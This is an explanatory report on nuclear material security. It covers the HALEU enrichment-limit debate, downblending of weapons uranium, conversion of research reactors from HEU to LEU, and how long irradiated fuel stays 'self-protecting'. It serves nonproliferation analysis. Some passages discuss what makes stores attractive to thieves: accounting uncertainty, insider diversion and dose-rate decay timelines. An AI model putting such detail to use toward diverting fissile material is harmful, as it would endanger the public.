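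Cosgrove and Read also objected that Kemp and colleagues had dismissed the drawbacks of a lower limit in one sentence. The limit would make some of the smallest reactors impossible. It would also rule out fast reactors, which need a high concentration of fissile material, unless they ran on plutonium. This seems a serious problem for the proposal. Plutonium is rated as usable in a weapon whatever reactor it came from, so if the limit pushed designers towards it, theft could become more rewarding.

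The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, pointed out that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years without any evidence of attempted diversion. It objected to the claim that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb", and argued that any change to the limit should go through the IAEA. According to Maize, three of the *Science* authors replied in January 2025 that the existing standards came from a time when HALEU existed only in small quantities. Their reply seems right about the 60-year record, which shows little about how attractive a store with tonnes of HALEU would be.

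Cosgrove and Read accept that estimating the difficulty is nearly impossible without classified information, so nobody can settle the technical question in public. The figure of merit doesn't help, because it is based on the 20 percent line. Both sides accept that a new study is reasonable. NNSA (2025) responded that it was finalising plans to commission one from the National Academies, and that its own evaluations of HALEU are largely classified. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, still argues that governments have not adequately considered the risk of terrorism from HALEU in power reactors.

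Uranium blended down from 93 percent to 19.75 percent enrichment is much less useful to a thief, but its owner cannot be sure it is useless. Kemp and colleagues agree that fuel enriched to 4.5 percent cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction.

### Megatons to Megawatts

The largest downblending programme so far turned uranium from Russian warheads into fuel for American power stations. In 1993, Russia agreed to blend down 500 tonnes of HEU over 20 years. USEC, an American company that began as a government corporation, bought the LEU and sold it to electricity companies. By the time the last shipment arrived in December 2013, Russia had delivered about 14,400 tonnes of LEU, which had provided roughly a tenth of American electricity.

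These figures imply about 29 kilograms of LEU for each kilogram of HEU, close to the 30.5 kilograms in the second example above. Russian plants converted the metal to uranium hexafluoride gas and mixed it with blendstock enriched to 1.5 percent at a pipe junction.

The mass balance also helped with verification. From 1999, American instruments at the first of the blending plants continuously measured enrichment and flow in the HEU, blendstock and product pipes, which met at a junction. If the measurements satisfied the equation above, the HEU was going into the LEU. American monitors could also make up to 24 visits a year to four Russian plants, where they used portable detectors to check the contents of containers. Russian monitors had matching rights at American sites, to confirm that the LEU went into civilian fuel.

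The Americans did not watch the warheads being dismantled, so they could not prove that the HEU had come from weapons. This was a gap for arms control, but it matters less for preventing theft, since a kilogram of HEU is equally attractive to thieves whether or not it was ever in a warhead.

Commercial interest kept the programme going for two decades but also disrupted it. USEC paid Russia for the enrichment work in the LEU, but a dispute over payment for the natural uranium in it held up deliveries until the US and Russian governments settled it in 1999.

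Russia still has several hundred tonnes of HEU. If thieves go to the weakest site, as Bunn argued, removing 500 tonnes reduced the risk of theft mainly where it emptied a building or ended a process. The tonnage alone is a poor measure of that reduction, and probably a better measure of how much a future Russian government could put back into weapons.

### Savannah River

The main American example is the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which includes H Canyon, a chemical separations plant that dates from the early 1950s. Between 2003 and 2011, the site blended about 14.9 tonnes of HEU into 301 tonnes of 4.95 percent LEU, according to Nuclear News' *Savannah River Site could produce 3.1 MT of HALEU* (2025). The LEU went into the reactors of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned electricity company.

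The next project stops at a much higher enrichment. Under the Department of Energy's *Amended Record of Decision* (2025), the site will blend about 2.2 tonnes of HEU, stored as a liquid in H Canyon, into HALEU. Nuclear News reports that the HEU will be blended with natural uranium and is expected to yield 3.1 tonnes of HALEU.

Because that is a small increase in mass, the mass balance implies that the original liquid cannot average much more than 28 percent uranium-235 if the product is to stay below 20 percent. Blending will drop the material to level E, the lowest in DOE's table, and will move a large amount from Category I to Category II in the IAEA's table. But if Kemp and colleagues are right, it will reduce the material's usefulness to a thief much less than the change in legal class suggests. Blending the same liquid down to 4.95 percent would have removed that doubt.

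DOE had also decided in 2022 how to dispose of about 29.2 tonnes of spent fuel and related material in a storage basin at the site. H Canyon would dissolve it without recovering the uranium, and another plant would seal the dissolved material in glass with other radioactive waste. DOE said this would strongly support nonproliferation because it would permanently dispose of the HEU in the fuel.

The Department of Energy's *Amended Record of Decision* (2026) reversed that plan in February 2026. H Canyon will instead recover the uranium and blend it down to HALEU for about 13 years, starting in about 2028. The inventory contains enough HEU for up to 19 tonnes of HALEU, according to Nuclear News' *H Canyon restarts uranium recovery operations* (2026).

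The 2022 plan looks better than recovery as protection against theft, because it would have kept the HEU mixed with intensely radioactive waste throughout. Recovery separates the HEU from that waste, so for a time the plant holds material more attractive to thieves than either the spent fuel or the final product. The case for recovery is that reactor companies need the fuel and the country has few other sources of it.

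### Other uses for the same uranium

A declaration that HEU is surplus to weapons does not mean that anyone will dilute it. In 2005, the American government declared a further 200 tonnes surplus. GAO's 2026 report shows how it divided them:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fuel for naval reactors | 160 tonnes |
| Research reactors and medical isotopes | 20 tonnes |
| Downblending to LEU | 20 tonnes |

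American submarines and aircraft carriers run on HEU, and the United States cannot currently make more. It stopped producing HEU in 1992, and in 2013 it closed its last plant capable of enriching uranium for military use. Foreign uranium, or uranium from plants that use foreign technology, usually comes with a promise to use it only for peaceful purposes, which rules it out for the navy.

NNSA expects the naval stock to last until the 2050s. GAO mentions new demands that could use it up sooner, including a decision in May 2026 to pursue a nuclear-powered battleship. The stock also has to cover American support for Australia's planned nuclear submarines. To replace the stock, NNSA plans to enrich new HEU at a pilot plant in Tennessee, which would switch to this work around 2049. It preliminarily estimates that all its military enrichment plans would cost $36.8 billion up to 2052 and $140 billion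 up to 2105. These sums make downblending look expensive to the people who would have to replace the material.

So four fifths of this surplus stays attractive to thieves and needs guarding for decades. The choice can be defended on military grounds, but it limits how much downblending can improve security. If the 160 tonnes are 93 percent enriched, they contain about 30,000 times the IAEA's Category I threshold of 5 kilograms of uranium-235.

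Some of the uranium that NNSA blends down also serves the nuclear arsenal. The resulting LEU fuels two TVA reactors that make tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons. NNSA expects to finish this blending by 2027 and to have enough LEU to supply the reactors until the early 2040s. Blending still removes the thief's opportunity, because LEU of this kind is useless to him.

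### Where downblending goes wrong

Blending can temporarily make theft easier, because people have to take HEU out of storage, convert it, measure it and often move it to another site. Sealed containers in a vault are fairly simple to check because someone can count them. Once the material is flowing through pipes and tanks, the operator has to rely on measurements, which always have some error. If a plant handled 25 tonnes a year and its accounts were uncertain by 0.1 percent, 25 kilograms could be missing without anyone being sure.

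Insiders have exploited this weakness. In 1992, an employee at a Russian nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, took about 1.5 kilograms of HEU over several months, in portions small enough to pass as normal processing losses. A blending plant offers a dishonest worker the same kind of opportunity, although the institute was not downblending uranium.

Transport is another weak point. Megatons to Megawatts involved moving HEU long distances by rail between Russian plants. An alternative is to take the equipment to the material. NNSA's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* budget request for 2027 proposes sending a mobile melting unit to Norway to blend down the country's remaining HEU there. This approach best suits stocks that are too small to justify building a plant and would need heavy protection if shipped across the ocean.

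A second problem is that the market may pay the owner to stop diluting early. The United States has no commercial-scale source of HALEU, and reactor companies are competing for what the government can supply. Fifteen companies asked DOE for some, and in 2025 it made conditional commitments to eight. As of April 2026, DOE expected to have about 21.2 tonnes available by the end of 2028, and officials told GAO that demand would probably exceed supply. NNSA alone has promised 11.7 tonnes, partly from blended HEU and partly from scrap. An owner has little reason to dilute uranium to 4.95 percent when customers want 19.75 percent.

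The demand also affects material that was never HEU, or stopped being HEU long ago. In May 2026, NNSA announced the arrival of 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from Japan's Fast Critical Assembly, a research facility that had shut down. NNSA's *U.S. Secures Largest-Ever HALEU Shipment to Power American Nuclear Industry* (2026) calls this the largest single international uranium shipment in the agency's history and a "huge nonproliferation win". A British nuclear transport company and Britain's armed nuclear police helped transport the uranium. The shipment emptied a disused site, but NNSA intends to process the uranium for new reactors rather than dilute it further, so the security gain depends on how secure those reactors and their fuel factories are.

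Finally, downblending is slow. Megatons to Megawatts averaged 25 tonnes a year with four plants and a paying customer. Savannah River blended down less than 2 tonnes a year between 2003 and 2011. At that rate, it would need more than 80 years to process a stock the size of the navy's.

The 2.2 tonnes now waiting there show how long a small job can take. Site staff identified the liquid as a possible source of HALEU in 2019, and in 2023 DOE set a start date of 2025. By March 2026, the site expected its first production in October 2027 and its first shipment in January 2028, according to Weapons Complex Monitor's *Savannah River to supply 22.8 tons of uranium for DOE* (2026). If the site keeps to that schedule, the first delivery will come about nine years after the idea. The site has to guard the liquid as HEU until it is blended down.

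## Converting research reactors to low-enriched fuel

Downblending shrinks the stocks of HEU that governments already hold, but operators of research reactors that run on HEU have to keep ordering more of it for fuel. Since 1978, the United States has run a programme to help such reactors switch to LEU, at home and abroad. Once a reactor has switched, its site no longer needs to keep HEU for it.

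### Why civilian reactors used HEU

Research reactors produce neutrons rather than electricity. Scientists use the neutrons to study materials, and companies use them to make medical isotopes and treat silicon for electronics. Most users want a high neutron flux, meaning many neutrons pass through a given area each second. The easiest way to get one is to pack a lot of uranium-235 into a small core.

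Research reactor fuel in the 1960s and 1970s usually consisted of plates of uranium-aluminium alloy with an aluminium skin, which could not hold much uranium. Designers compensated by enriching the uranium, often to 93 percent, about the level used in weapons.

Many of these reactors ended up at universities and small institutes, where students and visiting researchers come and go. Few of these institutions can afford the guards of a weapons plant, and fresh fuel is not radioactive enough to deter thieves. If thieves look for the weakest site, as Bunn argued, a few kilograms of HEU on a campus could matter more than tonnes in a military vault.

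The American programme set out to replace the HEU without significant losses in performance or safety, or significant added cost. It had little choice, since most of the reactors belonged to others, who had to agree. But this condition also means that a reactor keeps its HEU until an adequate substitute exists.

### Fitting in nearly five times as much uranium

A core that needs 1 kilogram of uranium-235 requires 1.08 kilograms of uranium at 93 percent enrichment. At 19.75 percent, just under the limit for low-enriched uranium, it requires 5.06 kilograms, or about 4.7 times as much. Almost all the extra metal is uranium-238, which rises from about 0.08 to 4.06 kilograms.

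The new fuel normally has to fit into the same space, because a larger core would mean rebuilding part of the reactor and would spread the neutrons out. Each cubic centimetre of fuel therefore has to hold about 4.7 times as much uranium, and usually somewhat more, because the added uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and the core needs extra uranium-235 to compensate. Designers can lower the required density somewhat by making the fuel layer in each plate thicker.

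Three fuels are the main candidates. Silicide fuel consists of particles of a uranium-silicon compound in aluminium. Dispersed uranium-molybdenum fuel has the same structure, but its particles are a metal alloy that contains more uranium. Monolithic uranium-molybdenum fuel is a solid sheet of the alloy, which is about 10 percent molybdenum, with no aluminium filler.

| Fuel | Uranium per cubic centimetre | Density of 93 percent fuel it can match | Status |
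|---|---|---|---|
| High-density silicide | 5.3 g | 1.1 g | Tests complete for Belgium's BR2, which awaits its regulator |
| Dispersed uranium-molybdenum | about 8 g | 1.7 g | Failed tests for high-power reactors, but suits a low-power Japanese facility |
| Monolithic uranium-molybdenum | 15 to 16 g | about 3.3 g | Promising tests, not yet qualified |

The silicide figure comes from Framatome, the French company that makes the fuel for BR2. The two uranium-molybdenum figures are estimates based on the densities of the metals, and the one for dispersed fuel assumes that the particles fill half of the layer. The third column is the second divided by 4.7.

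Silicide can therefore replace HEU fuel that was fairly dilute, which is why the programme could convert many ordinary research reactors decades ago. FRM II, a research reactor near Munich, is much harder to convert. When it started up in 2004, it already used silicide, but with uranium enriched to 93 percent. Other reactors were using such dense fuel to get rid of HEU, but FRM II's designers used it to get more neutrons, which left little room to increase the density later. Of the three candidates its operators studied, only the monolithic alloy makes LEU possible there, according to FRM II's *Facts on research and implication of the conversion*.

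### From the first calculation to a new core

A conversion starts with a feasibility study. Engineers model the reactor with the proposed fuel and calculate whether it would run for a full cycle, whether the controls could still shut it down, and how many neutrons would reach the experiments. For FRM II, they also required that the fuel element keep its outer shape, to avoid expensive changes in the reactor pool, and that the average flux at the instruments fall by no more than 10 percent. In November 2022, calculations showed that an LEU core could work in principle, and the operators chose the monolithic alloy the following year.

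The fuel then has to survive in a reactor. FRM II's operators allow one to two years to design a test, a year to make the samples, a year to irradiate them and let them cool, and another one to two years to examine them, so one round takes four to six years. Each round builds on the results of the last, so two rounds take eight to twelve years.

Fuel failures can set conversion back by years. When the German and Bavarian governments agreed in 2003 to convert the FRM II reactor, dispersed uranium-molybdenum fuel looked promising. By the end of 2004, some test plates had swollen and burst open in American and European reactors. Metallurgists changed the recipe, but further tests around 2013 showed that the changes were not enough, so the developers concentrated on the monolithic version.

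Technical University of Munich's *Important fuel test for FRM II successful* (2025) reports that two monolithic plates made in Europe passed a test in BR2 over two operating cycles. In November 2026, Framatome finished its first two plates at the full size that FRM II needs. It made them from depleted uranium, which works for testing the manufacturing method but not as fuel. According to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026), an assembly with real LEU plates is due to go into a reactor for testing in 2028. If the examination afterward takes the usual one to two years, the results will arrive around 2030.

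The operator next submits a safety case to the national regulator. BR2 is particularly hard to analyse because its core layout changes. The reactor runs for seven 30-day cycles a year, and its operators can rearrange the core between cycles to suit different users. The analysts therefore had to show that the new fuel was safe across the range of layouts the reactor uses. According to *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (gHale, 2026), more than a dozen specialists from Argonne National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, have supported this conversion over about ten years.

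Heat is one of the main subjects of such an analysis. Water flows past the plates to cool them, but if a plate gets too hot, boiling at its surface can stop the water from carrying the heat away. *HFIR LEU High Density Silicide Dispersion Optimized Design Steady-State Heat Transfer Analyses*, a study of the High Flux Isotope Reactor in Tennessee, calculated how close an LEU core would come to that point at the limits for water temperature, flow and pressure. The question is pressing there because the LEU core would have to run at 95 megawatts to match the HEU core's performance at 85.

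Once the regulator agrees, the operator loads the new fuel and compares the core's behaviour with the predictions. Kyoto University has recently reached this stage. Its critical assembly is a very low-power reactor with three cores, which researchers rearrange to test reactor designs and train students. One core received ordinary silicide fuel in 2024. The other two needed a new dispersed uranium-molybdenum fuel. A South Korean institute made the alloy powder, and Framatome pressed it into hundreds of aluminium-clad pieces. The fuel was in place by December 2025, but the facility, idle since 2021, still needed the Japanese regulator's permission to restart, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025).

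Kazakhstan's IGR reactor is at a much earlier stage. Its fuel is uranium in graphite blocks rather than metal plates, so it needs a different solution. By January 2026, Kazakh engineers had made experimental fuel assemblies and full-size graphite blocks with LEU. They and their American partners then discussed how a factory could produce the fuel in quantity (National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan, *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program*, 2026). They also agreed to calculate how much the reactor's performance would change if the factory's fuel differed slightly from the specification.

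### When the old fuel stays behind

A reactor can run entirely on LEU while its old HEU sits in a storage pool next door. This is the most common way for a conversion to look complete when it isn't. The new core may make the site only slightly less attractive to a thief, because he can still take the HEU.

The old stock may include unused fuel elements, which are the easiest to steal. The radioactivity that protects used elements fades with age, but their uranium usually remains highly enriched, because a research reactor burns only part of the uranium-235 before it needs new fuel.

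Argonne National Laboratory's *RERTR 2023 Program* (2023), the schedule of a conference on reactor conversion, lists a talk on using silos to store irradiated HEU from Kazakhstan's IVG.1M reactor. IVG.1M has converted to LEU, so at least some of its old fuel seems to have remained after the conversion. Silos may make that fuel much harder to reach without making it less attractive.

Shutting a reactor down does not solve the problem either. Venezuela's RV-1 dates from the 1960s, when the United States was sharing civilian nuclear technology under its Atoms for Peace programme. The reactor closed in 1991, and most of its used fuel left in 1999, but 20 fuel assemblies of British origin and some American fuel and parts remained. American teams and their international partners removed the last of the HEU in 2026, 35 years after the reactor closed, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA, EM team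 up to move spent fuel from Venezuela reactor* (2026). The visit to check the available equipment and whether everything would fit took place in March, only months before the shipment, so the technical work seems to have been a small part of the delay.

The fuel is now stored at the Savannah River Site. Removal puts HEU under better guard at a site that already has a lot of it, but somebody still has to dilute or dispose of the material.

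Kyoto instead sent away its irradiated HEU in 2021, before the replacement fuel was ready, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA converts its 110th research reactor following decade-long effort in Japan* (2024). This meant the conversion could not be declared complete while that HEU was still on site, but it left researchers and students without the reactor for years. An operator with paying customers would probably refuse to do the same.

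NNSA, which runs the programme, treats conversion and removal as separate jobs with separate budgets. Its removal staff pack and ship the old material, and sometimes offer the owner LEU or other incentives to give it up. For fiscal 2027, they aim to remove 15 kilograms of weapons-usable material from other countries or confirm that it has been dealt with, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. They also plan to buy transport casks and a mobile crane to collect used fuel at short notice.

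Operators also need somewhere to send the new fuel once it has been used. In 2024, French regulators authorised changes at a reprocessing plant so that it could treat used LEU silicide fuel from research reactors. The company Orano has since asked the French government to prepare an agreement with Belgium on BR2's used fuel, according to a decision by the French nuclear safety authority (ASNR, 2026). Without such arrangements, an operator that converts its reactor might run out of space in its storage pool.

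### What the count of 111 includes

By the end of September 2025, NNSA had converted 111 HEU facilities around the world or confirmed that they had shut down. The total includes plants that make medical isotopes as well as reactors. Kyoto's critical assembly appears twice, as number 110 for its first core and number 111 for the other two.

By 2017, the count had reached 95, made up of 69 conversions and 26 shutdowns. Shutdowns belong in a count of reduced demand because a closed reactor needs no more HEU, but they don't show that LEU can do the same work. Neither a conversion nor a shutdown proves that the old fuel has been removed.

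The count has also grown more slowly in recent years. The programme added more than 26 facilities between 2009 and early 2016, or nearly four a year, but has added about two a year since 2017. Most of the easier reactors have converted or closed, and the remaining ones need fuels that did not exist when the programme began.

*Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (National Academies, 2016), a study that the US Congress requested, counted 74 civilian research reactors that still had some connection with HEU. That figure covers reactors that used HEU fuel, reactors that only had HEU on site, and one new reactor for which HEU fuel was planned (Dalton, 2016, *HEU 'Minimisation Programme' Is Needed On Worldwide Scale, Says Report*). Subtracting later conversions from 74 would therefore not give the number of reactors still running on HEU.

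### Medical isotopes

The programme has been more successful with medical isotopes than with the most powerful reactors. Hospitals use technetium-99m in scans for heart disease, cancer and other conditions. Molybdenum-99 decays into it within days, so hospitals need a constant supply. Producers make molybdenum-99 by putting small pieces of uranium, called targets, into a reactor for a short time and then extracting the molybdenum chemically.

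For decades, the targets contained HEU. This created a second stream of weapons-usable uranium, separate from the reactor's fuel, that went regularly to the reactor and then to a chemical plant. All the major producers have now stopped using HEU.

Belgium's BR2 reactor produces about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99. That industry has converted to low-enriched uranium, but the reactor itself still runs on uranium enriched to 93 percent, so reactor fuel and isotope production need to be considered separately. *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) reports that the United States supplies this uranium and last approved an export licence for it in May 2023.

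Isotope producers can also still have HEU after they stop using HEU targets. Targets spend only a short time in a reactor and use up very little of their uranium-235, so the residue from HEU targets is still HEU. The Belgian isotope producer IRE stored its residues at its site in Fleurus. World Nuclear News' *Belgian regulators OK isotope residue facility* describes plans to treat them at a new plant in Mol, where BR2 is also located. The plant was due for completion in 2025.

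### The reactors that remain

FRM II's operators list eight high-performance reactors and neutron sources outside Russia that still use HEU, all of it enriched to 93 percent. They say nobody has yet converted a reactor of this kind.

| Reactor | Power | Intended fuel | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR2, Belgium | 100 MW | Silicide | Safety case with the regulator, approval sought in 2027 |
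| FRM II, Germany | 20 MW | Monolithic alloy | Licence application submitted, test assembly due in 2028 |
| RHF, France | 58 MW | Not settled here | Operator belongs to a European group that develops the fuels |
| MITR, NBSR and MURR, United States | 6, 20 and 10 MW | Monolithic alloy | NNSA and the NRC are discussing what licensing requires |
| Advanced Test Reactor, United States | 250 MW | Monolithic alloy | Due to operate until at least the early 2050s |
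| High Flux Isotope Reactor, United States | 85 MW | Silicide | Design and safety studies |

BR2 will probably be the first to convert. Its operator, SCK CEN, tested three LEU elements in 2023, and Framatome delivered three more in 2025 to show that it could manufacture them reliably. World Nuclear News' *Framatome to supply low-enriched fuel for Belgium's BR2 research reactor* reports no defects in those either. SCK CEN's *BR2 uses low-enriched uranium as fuel* gave 2026 as the target for conversion. SCK CEN now hopes for approval in 2027 and conversion soon afterwards, which is a short delay for this programme.

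Conversion of the American reactors is less certain, partly for political reasons. In its budget request for fiscal 2026, the Department of Energy proposed to stop work on converting the six American high-performance facilities. These are the five laboratory and university reactors in the table that are regularly refueled with HEU, plus a small critical assembly. The department wanted the money for "higher priority national security work" and planned to spend what was left on finishing current tests and writing up the data. The budget for reactor conversion and uranium supply would have fallen from $143 million to $63 million. Congress kept it at $143 million, and the request for 2027 is $118 million.

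NNSA was still carrying out the project in May 2026, according to GAO's *Action Needed to Approve Advanced Test Reactor Spent Fuel Plan* (2026), and in June it met the NRC to discuss the reactors at MIT, the University of Missouri and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But the 2027 request gives no date for converting any of them. Interruptions badly harm a programme that depends on tests done in sequence, because specialists leave and factories stop preparing to make the fuel.

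The Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho is the hardest case. The US Navy is its main user and regularly takes more than half of its capacity, so any loss of performance would affect submarines and aircraft carriers. It is also one of the places where NNSA tests the new LEU fuels, so getting rid of HEU elsewhere depends partly on an ageing reactor that itself runs on HEU. Over the decade to March 2025, it operated for an average of 121 days a year, while the Navy wanted 200.

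Even if this reactor converted tomorrow, its used fuel would remain. In May 2025, one storage building in Idaho held 3,432 of its used fuel elements, about three tonnes in all. The United States still has no permanent repository for them.

Russia is the largest unknown. FRM II's list excludes it, and the American total of 111 covers only facilities that NNSA has converted or checked, so neither shows how many Russian reactors still use HEU. There is also no Russian timetable to compare with the dates for BR2 and FRM II. The National Academies' inventory is now ten years old, so it is less reliable for Russian reactors today than for those operating when it was compiled.

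### Is conversion worth the trouble?

Many researchers object that they will lose neutrons. At FRM II, for example, the limit on lost flux is 10 percent, and a loss of that size would make an experiment that has to collect a fixed number of neutrons take about 11 percent longer. That matters at a facility where scientists compete for time, but it is much smaller than the loss from poor reliability at the Advanced Test Reactor, which ran for 40 percent fewer days than the Navy wanted. An operator can sometimes avoid losing flux by running at higher power, as the Tennessee study proposes, though this makes cooling harder.

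Cost is a fairer complaint, because the operator does much of the work while the benefit goes to everyone a stolen bomb might threaten. This is a good reason for governments to pay, and they mostly do. Germany and Bavaria share the cost of the research for FRM II, Bavaria pays for the conversion itself, and the European Union contributes smaller sums. FRM II's operators put the cost in the low tens of millions, which is small beside the $1.26 billion the American government expects to spend to keep the Advanced Test Reactor running for another 20 years. It is less clear who will supply the fuel. NNSA relies on the 20 tonnes of HEU set aside for research reactors and medical isotopes, which will last until 2040, according to the GAO report of August 2026. After that, the converted reactors will need another source.

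Delay has done more damage to the programme's credibility. FRM II's 2003 licence required conversion by the end of 2010 if a suitable fuel was available. None was, so the reactor could lawfully continue on HEU. FRM II's *The way to conversion* reports that German courts confirmed this in 2024 and in a final ruling in August 2025. A deadline with that condition puts little pressure on an operator. But the burst plates were a real obstacle, and a stricter deadline would have closed the reactor without producing a better fuel.

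The National Academies' *Report Affirms the Goal of Elimination of Civilian Use* (2016) suggested that reactors waiting for LEU fuel could first move from weapons-grade uranium to HEU of lower enrichment. At 50 percent enrichment, a core needs about 1.9 times as much uranium as at 93 percent, compared with 4.7 times for LEU. The fuel would become less useful to a thief years sooner than if the reactors waited for LEU, but it would still be HEU and would need its own tests and licence. The idea made most sense when LEU fuel was far off. BR2 is now so close to converting to LEU that an interim fuel would be a waste of effort. The case is better for the Advanced Test Reactor, which has decades still to run.

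The United States may not be following its own policy. The Department of Energy plans to fuel the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment in Idaho with more than 600 kilograms of HEU. Physics Today's *DOE plans bomb-grade uranium fuel for Idaho reactor* (2023) describes it as a six-month experiment with an output of only 200 kilowatts. The reactor's fuel is a molten salt, and its developers, including TerraPower and Southern Company, want data for a commercial design. The government is paying $90 million of the $113 million cost.

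In a letter, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Proposed MCRE Reactor Violates U.S. Nonproliferation Policy of HEU Minimization* (2023), a group of nonproliferation experts asked the department to reconsider, pointing out that the reactor's fuel would be enough for dozens of weapons. An article in *Scientific American* added that other countries would reject a double standard and would buy HEU from Russia or build their own enrichment plants.

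The developers reply that the experiment could lead to a useful new kind of reactor, including compact versions for ships. Idaho National Laboratory has helped to produce the first fuel and expects operation by 2030. Because the experiment is a fast reactor, HEU probably does make it smaller and simpler. The extra risk of theft may also be modest, because the uranium already exists and a federal laboratory can guard it far better than a university.

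The damage to the conversion programme is harder to dismiss. The experiment would use 40 times as much material as NNSA hopes to remove from other countries in 2027. American officials have spent decades persuading foreign scientists to accept longer experiments and years of paperwork so that civilian sites can stop using HEU. Those scientists can reasonably ask why a six-month American experiment should be an exception.

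## Testing whether radiation protects irradiated fuel from theft

A research reactor that has converted to LEU may still keep used HEU fuel in its storage pool. Regulators allow lighter guarding of such fuel if it is radioactive enough to endanger anyone who handles it, and they call it *self-protecting*. The usual test is an unshielded dose rate of more than 100 rem per hour (1 gray per hour) at about one metre. Critics have argued since the 1970s that this threshold is far too low to stop a determined thief, and the main laboratory studies support them.

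### Where the threshold came from

The number dates from April 1969, when it appeared in the first American rule on the physical protection of nuclear material. Ten years later, the NRC's commissioners asked their staff what it was based on. Denton, the head of the office that regulated reactors, replied in *Report on the Self-Protection Criterion* that it was meant to deter thieves rather than disable them. The concern at the time was a single thief who was neither organised nor very sophisticated.

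DOE explains the same number differently. Durán, Garrett and Garrett (2010), in *Used Fuel Storage Security*, trace it to a dose of 350 rem, which specialists then expected to kill half of the people who received it. The department counted material as highly radioactive if it would deliver that dose within 3 hours. Dividing 350 by 3 gives 117 rem per hour, which DOE rounded to 100. The guide containing the definition dates from 1995, so the number may predate this reasoning.

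T. G. Williamson (1978), who ran the University of Virginia's research reactor and had to follow the rule, was unsure what it was for. He wrote to the NRC that if the radiation was meant to incapacitate a thief, the threshold should depend on how much nuclear material the fuel contains. Under the existing rule, an assembly with 160 grams of uranium-235 and one with 775 grams both had to reach 100 rem per hour.

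Williamson proposed 0.4 rem per hour for each gram instead. The lighter assembly would then need only 64 rem per hour and the heavier one 310. This would have helped his own reactor, which used lightly loaded fuel, but his objection is sound. A bomb-maker needs a certain total amount of uranium, and a threshold for each item doesn't account for how many items it takes to reach that amount.

The IAEA published its recommendations in revised form in 1975, and they included the same threshold. The three sets of rules treat fuel that passes the test very differently:

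| Rules | Test | Treatment of fuel that passes |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | More than 1 gray per hour at 1 metre | May drop one category, for example from I to II |
| NRC, as of 2011 | More than 100 rem per hour at 3 feet from any accessible surface, and not readily separable from other radioactive material | Exempt from most requirements for physical protection |
| DOE | At least 100 rem per hour at 1 metre | Level E, so Category IV in any quantity |

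Fresh HEU fuel assemblies containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 are in Category I under both the IAEA and DOE tables. If similar assemblies came out of a reactor with 25 kilograms of uranium-235 left and passed the radiation test, they could be in Category II under the IAEA table and would be in Category IV under DOE's. In the NRC's copy of the IAEA table, the reduction is explicitly optional and lasts only while the radiation stays above the threshold.

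The American exemption allowed research reactors to keep a lot of HEU under fairly light guard. In *A Reevaluation of Physical Protection Standards for Irradiated HEU Fuel*, a 2002 conference paper, Lyman and Kuperman wrote that a reactor could hold several times the Category I quantity under Category II rules, as long as less than 5 kilograms of it was fresh or no longer radioactive enough for the exemption. One university's licence covered 29 kilograms of HEU, of which no more than 2 could be unirradiated.

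### Checking a fuel assembly

Measuring an assembly's dose rate directly means taking a dangerous object out of its pool. Pond and Matos (1996), at Argonne National Laboratory, instead calculated dose rates for the flat-plate fuel that many research reactors use, in *Photon Dose Rates from Spent Fuel Assemblies with Relation to Self-Protection*. An operator can use their curves to estimate how long an assembly will pass the test. The estimate requires the number of grams of uranium-235 the assembly has burned, the share of the original uranium-235 this represents, and the assembly's average power per kilogram of uranium-235.

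An assembly that began with 280 grams of uranium-235 and burned 40 percent of it has burned 112 grams. For the assembly to reach 100 rem per hour, each burned gram has to contribute about 0.9 rem per hour. According to the calculations, the assembly stays at or above 100 rem per hour for about 4 to 7 years after it leaves the reactor. If it burned 60 percent, or 168 grams, each gram has to contribute only about 0.6 rem per hour, and the assembly stays at or above 100 rem per hour for about 10 to 15 years.

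The ranges reflect how quickly the fuel burns. At the lowest power considered, burning 40 percent takes almost ten years, and many of the short-lived fission products decay while the fuel is still in the reactor. At the highest power it takes less than four months, so more of them remain when the fuel comes out.

These periods are shorter than those Argonne first published. Pond and Matos (1995), in *Photon Dose Rates from Spent Fuel Assemblies with Relation to Self-Protection*, gave 6 to 9 years for the first case and 15 to more than 20 for the second. A revised method then lowered the dose rates in air by 15 percent. This small correction removes years of protection because the dose rate falls slowly by that stage, so an operator whose fuel is near the limit should be wary of relying on a calculation alone.

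Pond and Matos also worked out where a detector in the pool would give the same reading as a detector one metre away in air, so that staff can check an assembly without lifting it out. But the reading depends on which side of the assembly the detector faces, and the criterion they used does not specify the side, only the distance, so two careful operators could disagree about whether the same assembly passes.

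The assembly is still worth stealing when its radiation no longer protects it. Uranium that was originally 93 percent enriched is still roughly 80 percent enriched after 40 percent burnup, and about 70 percent enriched after 60 percent burnup. Thirty assemblies at 40 percent burnup contain about 5 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA's threshold for Category I. A pool holding them could therefore move from Category II to Category I as the radiation decays, even if nobody touches the fuel.

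### How the protection fades

Most of the radiation from older fuel comes from caesium-137 and the short-lived barium it decays into. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years. Once most of the shorter-lived fission products have gone, which takes 20 to 30 years in power-reactor fuel, the dose rate D falls with time t, in years, according to:

D(t) = D(0) × 2^(−t/30)

The dose rate takes about a century (30 × log2 10 years) to fall tenfold. Once caesium dominates, fuel that gives off 1,000 rem per hour will pass the test for another 100 years, while fuel that gives off 200 rem per hour will pass for another 30.

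Assemblies from power stations are much larger than those from research reactors and contain far more fission products. Durán and her colleagues at two American government laboratories first estimated that fuel from boiling-water reactors would drop below the threshold after about 100 years, and fuel from pressurised-water reactors after 120 to 150. Their newer calculations gave dose rates about half as high. Updated factors for converting radiation into dose explained most of the difference, but the researchers could not yet explain the rest.

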